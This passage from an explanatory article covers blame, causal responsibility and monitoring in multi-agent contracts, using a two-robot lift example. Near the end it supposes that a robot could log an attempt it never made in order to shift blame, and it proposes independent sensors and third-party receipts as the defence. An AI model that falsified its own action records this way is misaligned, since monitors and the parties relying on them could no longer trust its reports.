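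If neither robot tries to lift, robot 0 could not have made the lift succeed by changing only its own choice. Robot 1's choice would have to change first, so k is 1 and robot 0's responsibility is 1/2. The same holds for robot 1. If only one robot tries, the other's choice determines whether the lift succeeds.

| What happens | Blame under O₀(lift) | Causal responsibility of robot 0 | Causal responsibility of robot 1 |
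|---|---|---|---|
| Neither robot tries | Robot 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only robot 1 tries | Robot 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only robot 0 tries | Robot 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two accounts differ only when neither robot tries to lift. A penalty for breach should follow the first account, because the contract made robot 0 mainly responsible. An engineer who wants the next lift to succeed would learn more from the second, which shows that both robots need attention. The difference shrinks if the contract gives each robot its own obligation to lift, because Kharraz and colleagues then blame both when neither tries.

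The account also allows for a breach where no one is at fault. If one clause requires robot 0 to lift and another forbids it, no behaviour could satisfy both, so neither robot is to blame. This exception covers only clauses that contradict each other, so it would not excuse a robot whose surroundings left it no permitted move.

Fault is harder to assign when agents get a second chance. In the paper's factory example, the robots get one more attempt after a failed lift. If robot 0 tries twice and robot 1 refuses twice, robot 1 is to blame. But if robot 0 gives up after the first refusal, the final failure is robot 0's fault, so it must try again to avoid blame, even if it expects robot 1 to refuse. A separate score counts the failures each robot later repaired, so a monitor can still distinguish a robot that always helps from one that helps only on the second attempt.

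#### What an agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks that all ten rifles are equally likely to be the one with live bullets, each has a blame of 1/10.

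Suppose robot 0 didn't try to lift and believed there was an 80% chance that robot 1 would. Its blame for the failure is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.9. If it had put the chance at 10%, its blame would be 0.55. The policing agent could instead calculate blame from what robot 0 should have believed. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its documented side effects. The doctor's blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs, but high given what a competent doctor would have believed. A seller that hired a subcontractor without checking its record could be at fault in the same way.

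Neither account covers intentions or moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure also depends on how the case is modeled. Suppose B's network was down and C's phone was full, and either alone would have stopped the message. In a model with only these two facts, both are causes, each with a responsibility of 1/2. A more detailed model can also show that the message stopped at the network and never reached the phone. The network failure is then the only cause.

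### What a monitor needs to see to assign fault

A camera pointed at the shelf can show that the package never arrived, which is enough to prove the breach. But all three failures in the table look the same to that camera, so it can't show who was at fault. How much more the monitor needs to observe depends on the question:

| Question | What the monitor needs to know |
|---|---|
| Was there a breach of O₀(lift)? | Whether the lift succeeded |
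| Which robot is to blame under the contract? | Also whether robot 0 tried |
| How responsible was each robot? | Also whether robot 1 tried |
| How much blame does robot 0 deserve, given its beliefs? | Also what it expected robot 1 to do |

One extra sensor on robot 0 is enough to answer the second question. If robot 0 tried and the lift still failed, robot 1 can't have tried. This inference assumes that the lift always succeeds when both robots try. If a motor can jam or the package can be too heavy, the monitor also has to observe robot 1 and the state of the equipment.

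Kharraz and colleagues therefore define blame over a record of each robot's attempts, because a list of successful actions would omit the refusals. Ordinary commercial logs often have this gap. For example, a log of delivered messages doesn't record a seller's attempt to deliver a report that the buyer's server rejected. In a dispute about an outage, the monitor also needs data on where the message stopped and whether another route was available. For a delegated task, it needs the chain of instructions.

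Attempts are also easier to fake than results. Robot 0 could log an attempt it never made and shift the blame to robot 1, but it can't easily fake a package on the shelf. A force sensor in the gripper would be better evidence than the robot's own log. For a software agent, the equivalent is a receipt for the attempt, issued by a network or courier with no stake in the ruling.
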